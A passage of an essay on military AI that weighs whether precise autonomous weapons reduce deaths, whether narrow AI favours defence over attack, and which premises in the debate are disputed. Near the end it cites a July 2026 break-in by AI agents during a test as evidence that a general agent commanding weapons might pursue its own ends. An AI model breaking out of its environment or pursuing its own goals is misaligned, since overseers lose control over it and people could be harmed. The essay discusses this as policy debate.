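Supporters of military AI answer that its precision could reduce the other risks. The roboticist Ron Arkin, for example, thinks autonomous weapons could reduce civilian deaths. Maven quickly detected a shepherd in old drone footage, which suggests how AI could help prevent such deaths.

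Russell replies that this argument assumes armies will use the new weapons on the same occasions and against the same targets as the old ones. He compares this to assuming that armies would fire cruise missiles only where they once threw spears. He also sees a contradiction in claiming that disciplined soldiers break the rules so often that robots would do better, while trusting dictators and terrorists to program their robots to obey those rules. His objection is sound, but some of the new uses could save lives, so it shows only that greater precision might not reduce the number of deaths.

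Accurate targeting also has less effect on catastrophic risk than on everyday civilian harm. A better detector might have spared many families in small strikes, but an event that kills a million people would probably be a major war or a deliberate massacre. Accurate targeting does little to prevent either, and it can help an attacker find a rival's hidden nuclear launchers.

Narrow AI is more promising for defence. Russell does not object to automatic missile defences, because they aim at missiles, and he thinks AI that detects surprise attacks could be beneficial. Drexler expects advanced AI services to help detect and stop people who intend harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that researchers should look for structural benefits as well as risks. If narrow AI made defending a country much easier than attacking one, governments would have less reason to strike first, and structural risk would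 fall.

It is hard to make sure that defence gains more than attack. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list technologies that blur the difference between the two as a danger in their own right, and a drone that shoots down other drones may need few changes to attack people. An attacker can also choose which city to strike. If a group with 10,000 small drones could attack any one of 100 cities, a government that wanted one interceptor for each drone would need 10,000 in every city, or a million in total.

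### The premises in dispute

Drexler, Aguirre and Bengio compare narrow systems with general agents, while Russell and Simmons-Edler compare having autonomous weapons with having fewer or none. Much of this debate is therefore not a direct disagreement, and a person could consistently want armies to avoid general agents and also to give up small autonomous drones.

People disagree about how likely a general agent in command of weapons would be to pursue its own ends. Azhnyuk's comparison with artillery shells is reassuring only to those who think the likelihood is substantial, since otherwise keeping the AI narrow avoids little risk. The break-in of July 2026 is evidence that the likelihood is substantial, although those agents were taking a test and had no weapons.

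Another open question is how much the need for soldiers restrains governments and murderers. Russia has continued its invasion of Ukraine despite enormous losses, which suggests that some leaders will accept many deaths among their own people. If most aggressors are like that, autonomous weapons would lead to fewer additional wars than Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear. This objection is weaker against Russell's argument, because a terrorist group with ten members can't raise an army.

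People also disagree about whether armies can keep their software narrow once they have a reason to extend it. The addition of Claude to Maven suggests they may not be able to, and a software update could remove any limit after an inspector has checked it.
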